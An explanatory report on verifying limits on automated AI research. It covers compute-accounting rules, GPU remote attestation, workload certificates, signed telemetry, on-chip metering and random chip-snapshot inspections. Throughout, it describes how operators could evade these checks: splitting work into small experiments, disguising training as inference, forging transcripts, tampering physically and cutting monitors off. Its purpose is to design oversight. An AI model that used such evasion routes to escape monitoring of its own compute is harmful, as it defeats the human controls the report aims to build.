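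A regulator with the same records could close this gap by adding up all of a customer's jobs, whether or not they exchange data. The rule would then cap the customer's total computing, including work unrelated to research. The regulator would also need to know which customers belong together, since a company could rent through several subsidiaries. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends using financial and procurement intelligence to uncover covert projects. It estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B would cost about $441 million under the restrictions of one proposed agreement, and spending of that size is hard to hide. None of this helps much with a company that does its research in its own data centers, where no independent provider keeps the records.

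### What a rule could count

A rule could instead apply to certain models, to all experiments together, to work with a certain purpose, or to everything a company does for itself. These choices differ in which of the four workloads they restrict:

| Rule | Agents writing code | Reinforcement learning | Small experiments | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each training run | No | Only very large runs | No | No |
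| Approved models only | Not if their model is approved | Yes | Yes | Not if the model is approved |
| Cap on total experiment compute | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit by declared purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cap on internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If chips may run only approved models, reinforcement learning and training experiments have to stop or get special permission, because both produce new weights. A better model cannot replace the current agents until a regulator approves it. The approved agents could still do some useful research, such as writing faster inference code for their own model.

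A power reading can indicate that a cluster is running inference, but not which model it is running. To check the model, a verifier could rerun samples of the work on the approved model, or rely on a signed statement from protected hardware that a particular model produced a given output. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds few commercial services that provide such statements. Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not offer them for inference, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such service. The paper nevertheless estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement to supply them within two to three years by adapting their existing systems.

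A cap on total experiment compute deals directly with the problem of the thousand small runs. To check it, a verifier has to know how much of the cluster's time went to other things. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping for this purpose, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the remaining question is whether enough unexplained chip-hours are left for a violation. (A power meter cannot confirm the entries by itself, as Kimpson and colleagues point out.)

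Verifying research requires much more exact accounting of chips than verifying one huge training run. Suppose the verifier cannot account for 5% of 100,000 chips. Those 5,000 chips would need about 19 months for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the verifier might well notice something in that time. But in a single month they could complete 52 experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 400 the size of Anthropic's $18,000 project. The operator and the verifier would also have to agree on whether an experiment includes the tests of a new model and the work of the agents who designed them. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. For now, much of that information is available only inside the companies.

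Declared purpose comes closest to what policymakers care about. The Institute for Progress proposes identifying the automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks and, once they pass a threshold, giving companies incentives to move resources to other uses, such as serving customers, developing new applications, or research that makes AI safer. It does not specify which activities should count as risky.

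Chip measurements are almost useless for checking the purpose of research. Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models was safety research, but its chips would have done the same kind of work if the aim had been a more capable product. The evidence would have to come from code, internal documents and staff. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors inside some companies. *Total research transparency would be nice* discusses a more radical plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which parties to an international agreement would let one another see all AI research. That would make false declarations much harder to maintain, but companies would lose most of their trade secrets.

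Whether a cluster's use is internal or external depends on where its output goes, which is easier to observe than the output's purpose. The distinction also matters for risk because companies use their new systems internally first. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic entering and leaving a data center, with a focus on traffic that serves customers. If a verifier also knew the cluster's total computation, it could subtract the computation accounted for by customer traffic and treat the rest as internal.

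Counting the outgoing data would not be enough, because an operator could send out a lot of data with very little computing. A service that sends each token separately adds about 200 bytes of overhead to each one, many times the size of the token itself. The verifier would have to check that a declared model produced the answers. It would also have to check who the customers are, because a company could run its research agents through its own public service and pass them off as outside users. Real customers may be doing AI research too, which a cap on the developer's internal use would not limit.

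Some external capacity needs less checking. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and that the developers may have no operational control over the chips that run them. If the developers cannot move this capacity to research, a verifier can leave it out of the internal total.

### How coarse a rule can be

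A verifier can learn very little about research from a company's totals for training and inference, although these are the simplest figures to request. Suppose two companies each report 30% training and 70% inference. One fine-tunes models for its customers and uses the rest of its computing to serve those models. The other uses the 30% for experiments and the 70% for research agents and reinforcement learning. A fall in the training share would not show that research had slowed, since the company might have given more work to agents. To tell the two companies apart, a verifier needs evidence about individual workloads, such as which model ran and who received the output.

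Coarse rules have practical advantages. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing and its division between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. A rule that applies only to large users also does not affect most people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so that smaller projects can continue without oversight. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* discusses an even simpler measure, registering hardware above a memory threshold, which requires no inspection of the workload.

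Finer categories take more work and can fail in more ways. Kimpson's monitor, for instance, would need recordings of every permitted workload. If the verifier defines a permitted workload very broadly, an operator has more room to hide something inside it. Baker and colleagues add that even perfect verification of a technical rule does not guarantee that the rule achieves its purpose. For example, a company could fully comply with the limit on single training runs while automating all of its research.

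A cap on all internal computing seems to fit automated research best among the coarse options. It covers the agents, the reinforcement learning and the experiments, so a company gains nothing by passing off one as another. It would also restrict safety research and ordinary office use of AI, some of which the Institute for Progress wants to encourage. A regulator could exempt safety research, but would then have to verify the purpose of the work, and companies would have a reason to label as much of it as possible "safety research".

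## How a chip proves what software it is running

A chip can supply some evidence of which model or code it is running, which power readings taken outside the chip cannot identify. In remote attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware and security settings that a verifier can check from a distance. Remote attestation is usually used with confidential computing, in which code runs in a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists both features for the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-center chips. Customers use them to keep data and models secret on machines they don't own. Verifying a limit on AI research would be a different use of the same features.

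### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Any chain of checks must start from something the verifier accepts without further proof, called the root of trust. In Nvidia's GPUs, this consists of circuitry on the chip and a key that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon, according to the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The chip signs its reports with a private key, and Nvidia provides a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

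When the GPU starts, secure boot checks that the firmware carries Nvidia's signature and refuses to run it otherwise. The hardware then blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. Measured start-up records what was loaded by hashing each component and its settings. The system keeps these hashes, called measurements, for later reports. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Attestation, which produces the reports, needs a private key that nobody can extract, because anyone who obtained it could forge them.

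The rest of the process has five steps:

1. The driver, which runs on the server's main processor (CPU), agrees on a session key with the GPU's firmware. From then on, the two exchange encrypted messages.
2. The verifier sends a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and the measurements.
3. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificates, including whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
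4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of its driver and firmware. A mismatch makes the attestation fail.
5. If everything matches, a key server releases a secret into the protected environment. The secret is often the key to an encrypted model, which Nvidia says never becomes readable to the host machine.

The GPU's report does not cover the software that sends work to the GPU. That software runs on the CPU in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host cannot read. Intel's and AMD's server processors produce their own signed reports, which include a hash of the software loaded into the virtual machine at launch. A service from Intel (2026) checks the CPU and the GPUs in one procedure.

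A chip can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. On some Hopper GPUs, a repair procedure permanently switches off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements. Nvidia warns that older drivers do not recognize the repair as legitimate, so a repaired chip can fail the check. A regulator would have to rule out such causes before treating a failure as a violation.

### The cost in speed

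Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic. Data in the GPU's own memory stays unencrypted, protected by access controls. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays come from moving data between the CPU and GPU, because the GPU cannot read the CPU's protected memory directly and everything must pass, encrypted, through a shared staging area. This cut the sustained transfer rate into the GPU from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, and even a tiny transfer took about a third of a millisecond to set up.

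Much of the slowdown therefore depends on how often the software sends something between the CPU and GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that each task the CPU submits to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. They simulated text generation with about 181 submissions per step, and each step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode. Bundling the whole step into one submission reduced the slowdown to 4%.

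| Workload | Chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | One B300 | 0.2% |
| Serving a model, well configured | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5% to 3% |
| Serving a model, before software fixes | B300 | 13% to 27% |
| Serving a model, standard software | One B200 | About 35% to 39% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10% to 13% |

Both teams work for confidential-computing companies, and Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. Still, they agree that most of the loss in serving is avoidable. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one of Yin and Wang's tests.

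The performance loss in training is harder to remove because, according to Asad and Grunseid, all of it comes from encrypted traffic between GPUs. An experiment that fits on one GPU should avoid it. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which a large training run needs, or the time it takes to complete attestation and start a protected virtual machine. Start-up time could matter a lot for a research cluster that launches thousands of short experiments.

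### What the report proves

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines every item in the result of a GPU attestation. The items cover the chip, its firmware and its settings, and whether the certificates and reference values are valid. None of them identifies a program, a model or a type of workload.

| Question | Answer from a valid GPU report |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which one? | Yes, with its hardware model and a unique ID |
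| Which driver and firmware is it running? | The versions, and whether the measurements match Nvidia's values |
| Are the security settings right? | Whether secure boot is on and debugging is off |
| Is it training or running a model? | No information |
| Is the work AI research? | No information |
| Does the operator have other chips? | No information |

Suppose one server fine-tunes a model while an identical one answers customers' questions. Their GPUs' attestation reports would differ in the chips' IDs, the nonces and the signatures, but not in anything related to the work. Nvidia says attestation confirms that systems are authentic, unmodified and "operating as intended", but an unmodified GPU can still run a forbidden training job.

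A report also describes the chip only at the time of the check. An operator could pass the check and later restart the chip with confidential mode off. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to show that approved firmware stays in place, either queries at random times with tight deadlines or a hardware counter that records any time the chip runs without properly signed firmware. A firmware update could also remove the option to disable secure boot, although people exploited flaws in manufacturers' earlier attempts to do this.

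### From measured code to a workload declaration

The CPU's report also includes a hash of the software in the virtual machine. Suppose a verifier approves a software image that can load only one model and that checks the hash of the model's weights before answering prompts. If the protections hold, a valid report for this image is good evidence that the machine served the approved model. A commercial inference service could work this way because its software changes only occasionally.

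If an image contains a general programming environment, its hash is the same whether an agent uses it to test a model or to train one, because the agent's code arrives after launch. The verifier could require a hash of that code as well, but research code changes all the time, and every edit produces a new hash. Nobody could keep a list of approved programs up to date for thousands of agents.

Baker and colleagues outline a scheme that does not need such a list. They assume that secure boot keeps approved system software (the firmware and operating system) on all the chips and CPUs in a cluster. This software oversees every job and issues a workload certificate, a signed record of how the job produced its results. The process has four parts:

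1. *Declaration.* The operator states whether the job is training or inference. It also states which regions of memory, or which data packets, will hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' data. The code needs no separate declaration, because the operator loads it onto the CPUs.
2. *Checking the declaration.* The system software compares these statements with the code and with the data as the job runs. In training, for example, the chips should be combining updates for the declared weights, and those weights should be the cluster's main output at the end.
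3. *Checking the rule.* The software tests whether the model, data and code meet the requirements, for example by running a safety evaluation.
4. *Certificate.* The system signs the results of the tests. It can instead sign a log of the job, which the verifier tests later in a protected environment or on a separate trusted cluster.

The memory regions matter because testing the wrong data would reveal nothing. An operator might point to the weights of a harmless model while the chips train a different one. The operator might also encode new weights in output that looks innocent, so the system software can't rely on examining what leaves the cluster. It can't rely on examining what enters either, since a model inside the cluster can generate training data. Baker and colleagues list reliably detecting such disguises as an open research problem. They cite a limited open-source version of workload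 certificates from 2023, but the full scheme is still only an outline.

Confidential computing is optional in this design, but it would help protect both sides' secrets. The verifier could run tests that the operator cannot see and prepare for, and the operator could limit the result to pass or fail so that the weights do not leak. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations in a small pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software.

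A valid certificate does not rule out other jobs that the operator has not disclosed. To reveal them, each chip could keep a count, which can only go up, of its certificates. If a chip reports a count of 412 and the company has handed over 409 certificates, three are missing. Including a nonce in the request for the count shows that the reported count is current. Compute accounting could also reveal missing jobs. Alternatively, a chip could lose some of its functions until it has delivered its certificates, as in a licensing scheme.

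A complete set of certificates would provide much of the information that some rules on automated research require. A verifier could see which model the agents were using and which jobs produced new weights, even if the company had divided its work into a thousand small experiments. The company would probably have to declare reinforcement learning as both training and inference. The certificates would not show why the company ran the jobs.

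### How chips in a cluster check one another

An operator could undermine the certificates by building a cluster in which only some chips run the approved software. Baker and colleagues write that chips without the software could exchange data that nobody logs, or a CPU without it could send unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip.

One proposal is for every chip to demand a verifier-signed certificate from the other chips in its cluster, showing that they run the required software. Alternatively, the main CPU could record the identity of every chip in the workload certificate, which would reveal an unexpected or missing chip. The check also has to remain valid after the first contact, or the operator could swap a chip later. Encrypting the connection is one solution, since a replacement chip would not have the session key. Chips could also challenge one another periodically.

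In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar exchange of cryptographic IDs before chips share data. They noted that Nvidia's H100 could encrypt its traffic with the CPU but would probably need extra hardware to encrypt its links to other GPUs. Blackwell now encrypts those links for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

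Attestation does not yet fully cover the network between GPUs. In the B300 servers that Yin and Wang tested, software on the host sets up the routes between GPUs. A customer can check the GPUs, but cannot yet obtain attested evidence of which routing software is running or which routes it has set. Nvidia publishes reference values for the firmware of some switches and network cards, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body. Those values identify firmware versions, but do not show how the operator has connected the machines. O'Gara and colleagues treat extending the checks to thousands of chips in many servers as an open question.

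### Signed telemetry

Attestation could also make workload classifiers more trustworthy by making it harder for an operator to forge the readings they depend on. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip generates a pair of keys, shares the public key with the verifier in advance, and signs its readings with the private key. Each batch of readings would also need a running number, so that the operator cannot repeat old readings or leave some out. The attestation report would show that the program collecting the readings is the approved one.

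A signature does not make a reading accurate. If someone has tampered with the meter, the chip will sign false values. Signing does not help against disguised training either.

Nvidia's current design also hinders detailed monitoring. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in full confidential mode, the GPU disables the counters programmers use to analyze performance, because outsiders could use them to infer what a customer is computing. A workload monitor needs to make the same kind of inference. Nvidia offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but re-enables the counters. A version for verification would have to let only the approved monitor read them.

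Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test that would combine several of these elements on two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. A separate board in the server will start before the host, verify the firmware of other components and sign the power readings. The chips will attest to which model is loaded. Another machine will compare this evidence with a signed list of the jobs that should be running. The institute will try to defeat the system under a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid cautions that it has not solved how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips.

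### Trust in the manufacturer

Every step of the attestation relies on Nvidia. The company fuses the keys into the chips, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that reports whether certificates are still valid. A verifier can compare a chip's report with the reference values on its own computers or have Nvidia's online service do it, but the values come from Nvidia either way. If Nvidia, or someone who stole its signing keys, signed firmware that gave false reports, those reports would pass every check.

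A US regulator might accept this dependence on the manufacturer when it inspects a US company. The Chinese government would have far more reason to doubt reports from Nvidia's chips, and the US government would have similar doubts about Huawei's. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the dependence. The two sides could start a compliant system together in a protected environment and use its measurements as the reference values. The verifier could approve firmware instead of the manufacturer, whose signing keys would be revoked.

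Hidden functions in the hardware are harder to rule out. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare it with the declared design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys the sampled chips. The manufacturer would also have to disclose enough of the design for experts to search it for back doors.

Chips from honest manufacturers can also have security flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. They also note that Nvidia's GPUs handle security on a processor with broader duties, although many of the experts they interviewed favored a separate, simpler module. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, and a verifier can use the version number in the report to reject old firmware. According to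 Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, servers with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support returning to earlier releases. Fixing a flaw in the silicon usually requires replacing the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### When the operator is under suspicion

Confidential computing protects a customer from the operator of the host machine. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, its main goals are to keep the host from reading or altering the customer's code and data. A limit on automated research creates a different conflict, because the AI company may be both customer and operator, while the regulator is an outsider.

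Nvidia's guidance for AI laboratories that use dedicated machines describes an arrangement that protects the laboratory from the owner of the infrastructure. Under this arrangement, the laboratory's own host software and administrators "remain trusted", but a regulator may have to treat those administrators as possible evaders.

Releasing secrets only after attestation is also much less useful when the company being checked trained the model itself. In Nvidia's reference design for confidential virtual machines, the model's provider holds the decryption keys, so whoever operates the machine has to pass attestation to use the model. A company that trained its own model already has the weights and can load them onto a chip with confidential mode switched off, without requesting a key. A regulator would therefore have to require reports from every registered chip and investigate when a report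 is missing.

Reversing the usual roles would make better use of the technology. The verifier's monitoring software would run in the protected environment, and the AI company would host it without being able to read or alter it. But the software would need access to the company's code and weights, so the company would want to inspect it first and restrict what it can send out. Baker and colleagues think a small, specialized operating system would be easier for both sides to examine than a general-purpose one, which can contain millions of lines of code.

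Even then, the company could cut off the monitor's power or network connection. Nvidia's confidential mode is not designed to protect against such interruptions. A cloud customer would notice the loss of service and could change providers, but a regulator would have to work out whether a gap in the record came from a fault or deliberate evasion.

### Physical access

An ordinary cloud provider has a reputation to protect and little reason to take its own servers apart, but a company or government evading a limit would have a motive to do so and would have the chips in its own building. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against basic physical attacks but not against sophisticated ones.

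In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that they had compromised the protections of recent Intel and AMD server processors, given physical access to the machines. According to SecurityWeek, they said this also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, because it relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine. Intel (2025) replied that it still considers such attacks out of scope, and AMD (2025) gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations. That may satisfy cloud customers who trust their provider's physical security, but a verifier cannot rely on a machine's report if a capable operator under suspicion has had unsupervised access to it.

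A verifier also needs to know which machine it has reached. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a weakness in a protocol that combines attestation with encrypted connections. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the protocol establishes that software is intact but not where the server is, and that a client can connect to a compromised machine without knowing it. None of seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection solved the problem. Inspectors could help by recording chip IDs on site, and location checks that use the chip's signing key might add some evidence.

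Ansari argues that hardware for governance should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because no chip is likely to withstand every attack by a state. Inspectors could put seals on servers, install cameras and examine a random sample of the servers. If an operator had opened 100 of 10,000 servers and the seals reliably showed it, an inspection of 300 servers would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the operator had opened only 10, the chance would be about 26%.

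With eight GPUs per server and the performance assumed in the earlier examples, 100 servers could complete eight experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 29 days. Ten servers would need about 36 days to complete one. Inspections on this scale would probably expose a hidden research program of moderate size, but an operator who needed only a few small experiments would have a good chance of avoiding detection.

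## Metering how much computation a chip performs

To enforce a cap on a company's experiments or internal use of AI, both sides need a total of the computation used that they can trust. Attestation can show that a chip runs approved firmware, but not how much work the chip has done. A meter could measure this by counting hours of use, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved. The choice of unit matters because the same work can look large in one unit and small in another.

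### Hours, energy, operations and data

Chip-hours are the easiest measure to record. Multiplying them by the chip's peak rate gives the most computation it could have done, but the actual amount may be much lower because idle hours count the same as busy ones. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks. An inspector who assumed 40%, as in the examples so far, would have estimated about twice the actual computation.

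The energy a chip uses per operation varies widely. On the A100, an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Most of this 25-fold range comes from the number format, since multiplying 32-bit numbers takes far more energy than multiplying 8-bit ones. The values of the numbers also change the energy used by a factor of almost two, because they determine how many transistors switch.

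Baker and colleagues suggest estimating a data center's total computation from sensors such as power meters and checking whether the declared jobs add up to it. They list modeling a workload's utilization and power use as an open problem. Power draw alone gives only a loose bound on the total, but Kimpson and colleagues find that the bound becomes tighter if the verifier can also rerun the declared work and observe the conditions under which the chip ran it.

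Arithmetic operations are the unit of most legal thresholds. Developers usually calculate them from the model's size and the speed of training. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives the standard definition of model FLOP utilization (MFU):

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP per second

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If a cluster training a 70-billion-weight model processes 1,000 tokens per second per chip, each chip performs 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, or 42% of a peak of 10<sup>15</sup>.

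Operation counts don't reliably show how busy a chip is when memory access limits its speed. When a chip generates text one token at a time, it spends much of its time fetching weights, so it can be fully occupied while its model FLOP utilization (MFU) is low. Counting the bytes moved would be a better measure of how busy the chip is, but a verifier could not convert bytes into FLOP without knowing which program was running.

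### Errors in the count

Nvidia's GPUs already record how often their matrix-multiplication units, called tensor cores, are active. Pedersen and colleagues turn this record into an estimate of utilization that requires no changes to the program:

utilization ≈ share of cycles with tensor cores active × clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

In controlled tests, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true figure for at least 95% of matrix multiplications, after a correction for padding. The chip pads matrices with zeros to fill tiles of a fixed size. This adds 2% to 3% to the work on average for large matrices that fit the tiles well, but can add more than 50% for very small ones. Counts for experiments on small models may therefore include more wasted work.

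Pedersen and colleagues also compared the counters with the utilization that training software reported for 608 real jobs. Utilization averaged about 25% by both measures, but the two differed by 6.2 percentage points on a typical job. Some of the largest differences came from mistakes in the software, so a developer's figures can be badly wrong even if nobody intends to deceive. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54% utilization when the counters showed 26%, because the software had overcounted the model's operations about threefold. Another reported 26% when the counters showed 34%. To save memory, that job ran the forward pass a second time in each step, which raised the computation per step from three units to four, but the software didn't count the repeat.

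The counters do not record the number format. If an H100's tensor cores run at 40% utilization for a day, the chip performs about 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in the TF32 format, 3.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> in 16-bit formats or 6.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> in 8-bit formats. A verifier who assumed the wrong format could misestimate the total by a factor of four. The format also affects whether a limit on operations or a limit on chip-hours is stricter. If a developer can train the same model in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, the number of operations stays about the same but the chip-hours may fall by half.

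Multiplications by zero also make the total ambiguous. Some training methods deliberately multiply many numbers by zero. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) counts these operations because the hardware performs them and they often improve the model. But some chips can skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern, so the same model can produce different counts on different hardware.

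Small, consistent metering errors add up on a large cluster. In 30 days at 25% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If every meter read utilization two percentage points too low, the meters would miss about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, enough for 50 experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each. Random errors would mostly cancel out across so many chips.

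### Linking a chip to a training run

A count of operations does not show which model they helped to train. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that connects individual chips to particular training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It has four steps:

1. *Snapshot.* At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and computes a hash of the weights in its memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each hash covers only part of it. The chip stores the hash, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer keeps the weights themselves.
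2. *Transcript.* The developer records how it trained each model, including the data in order, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals. It gives the verifier hashes of these records.
3. *Inspection.* Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. *Matching.* For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of a run that led to those weights. The verifier reruns parts of the run on a cluster that both sides trust, and then uses the transcript to check how much computation the run took and whether it followed other rules.

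The snapshots have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

The fourth step is the least certain because a developer might construct a false transcript that leads to the same weights, and nobody has shown that a verifier could always detect this. Other researchers have fooled a related method, proof-of-learning, and Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem.

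A developer could also present one long training run as many short ones, each starting from the previous run's final weights. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can check. Fine-tuning can't meet that requirement because it starts from an existing model, so the verifier would have to link the transcripts of successive runs and add up their computation.

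### How many chips to inspect

An inspection reveals a forbidden run only if the inspected chip took part in it and saved a snapshot at the time. The chance of both is

p = share of chips used in the run × chance that a used chip saved a snapshot

If a chip saves *f* snapshots per day on average, at random times, the chance that it saves at least one in *T* days is 1 − e<sup>−fT</sup>. In Shavit's example, chips save one every ten days on average, so the chance over a 30-day run is 95%.

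Each inspection misses the run with probability 1 − p. If inspectors choose *n* chips at random from a large stock, the chance that every inspection misses is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose a company with 100,000 chips must not train any model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A snapshot taken before a run passes that limit doesn't prove a violation, because the company might have stopped in time. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of detection for runs of at least twice the limit, and counts only snapshots from the second half of the run. At 40% utilization, the second 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes 30 days on about 9,600 chips, or 9.6% of the company's stock, so p is 0.096 × 0.95, or about 9.2%. If the rule instead banned a single experiment of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which takes 29 days on 100 chips, p would be only about 0.09%.

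| Chips inspected | Chance of catching the large run | Chance of catching the small experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 1% |
| 24 | 90% | 2% |
| 50 | 99% | 5% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 25% |
| 2,400 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

A developer gains little by doing the run on fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more time to find it. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time raises that chance.

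Shavit also estimates that detecting a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Enforcing a limit near the 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> or so FLOP used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take about 2.4 million inspections a year, even if the 10 million chips were only as fast as H100s.

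### What exists so far

Ansari's April 2026 review rates on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cites an earlier assessment that found no working prototypes. The review also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and that wide deployment would take another four years.

Nvidia's existing counters already work across large fleets, but a meter that withstands tampering is still missing. Ansari considers adapting the existing counters the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined evader, because they are accessible through firmware and Nvidia designed them for debugging. They might be good enough for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate. For international agreements, Ansari favors a separate processor in a protected enclosure.

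*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes efforts by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab to sign records of the software and data used in training, with keys held in the CPU and GPU. An auditor could use these records to check how a developer trained a model, though the developer could still do other work without recording it.

### Adding up counts from many chips

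When a model is trained on thousands of chips, measuring the total computation requires combining the counts from all of them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a verifiable "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. A verifier could trace the receipts back to the random weights at the start of training and add them up. Each AI chip would have a guarantee processor, a small separate processor that checks the chip's work.

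Petrie and Aarne work out how to do this without counting anything twice. In their design, all data entering or leaving an AI chip passes through its guarantee processor, and the system works as follows:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on to clear its memory. The guarantee processor then creates a new session ID and sets the chip's count to zero.
2. As the chip works, the guarantee processor updates the count, using performance counters or the code that the chip executes.
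3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists the count for every session ID it has received as well as its own.
4. The receiving processor adds any new IDs to its log. If an ID is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. When data leaves the cluster, a signed certificate with the full log goes with it.

The counts in a log add up to the computation that could have contributed to the data. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log then has separate entries of 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which give the correct total of 3,000. If each message carried only a running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. The processors also authenticate the data they exchange,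 so that an operator cannot alter a log in transit.

A log with a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. They suggest summarizing groups of chips if the logs become too long.

Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle because it could contain the results of earlier computation missing from the log. An auditor could certify that the data came from people, or the system could delay accepting it. If a cluster had to stop after every 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and wait three months before continuing from the saved weights, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take at least 30 months. The system could accept small amounts of unexplained data without delay if it kept a running total.

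The log also leaves out work whose results are never used. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate training data. These attempts use computing power, but the counts for later results don't include it.

### Counting changes in the weights

A simpler device would only look for signs that a model is changing. In one proposal, a small controller on the chip's circuit board, either added or already there, would hash the weights sent to the chip and record each distinct hash. A chip that serves customers might use the same few models for weeks. Training produces new weights at every step, so one update per second would create 86,400 different sets a day. Under the proposal, a few thousand sets would suggest that no training had taken place, and a huge number would suggest that it had.

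The controller would probably need access to the chip's memory, because training often updates weights there and the weights may never pass through the board between steps.

The method could detect some reinforcement learning that a workload classifier would label as inference. If a company generates attempts on one group of chips and trains the model on another, the first group runs only inference but keeps receiving new weights. With an update every five minutes, each of those chips would use 288 sets of weights a day and pass 2,000 within a week.

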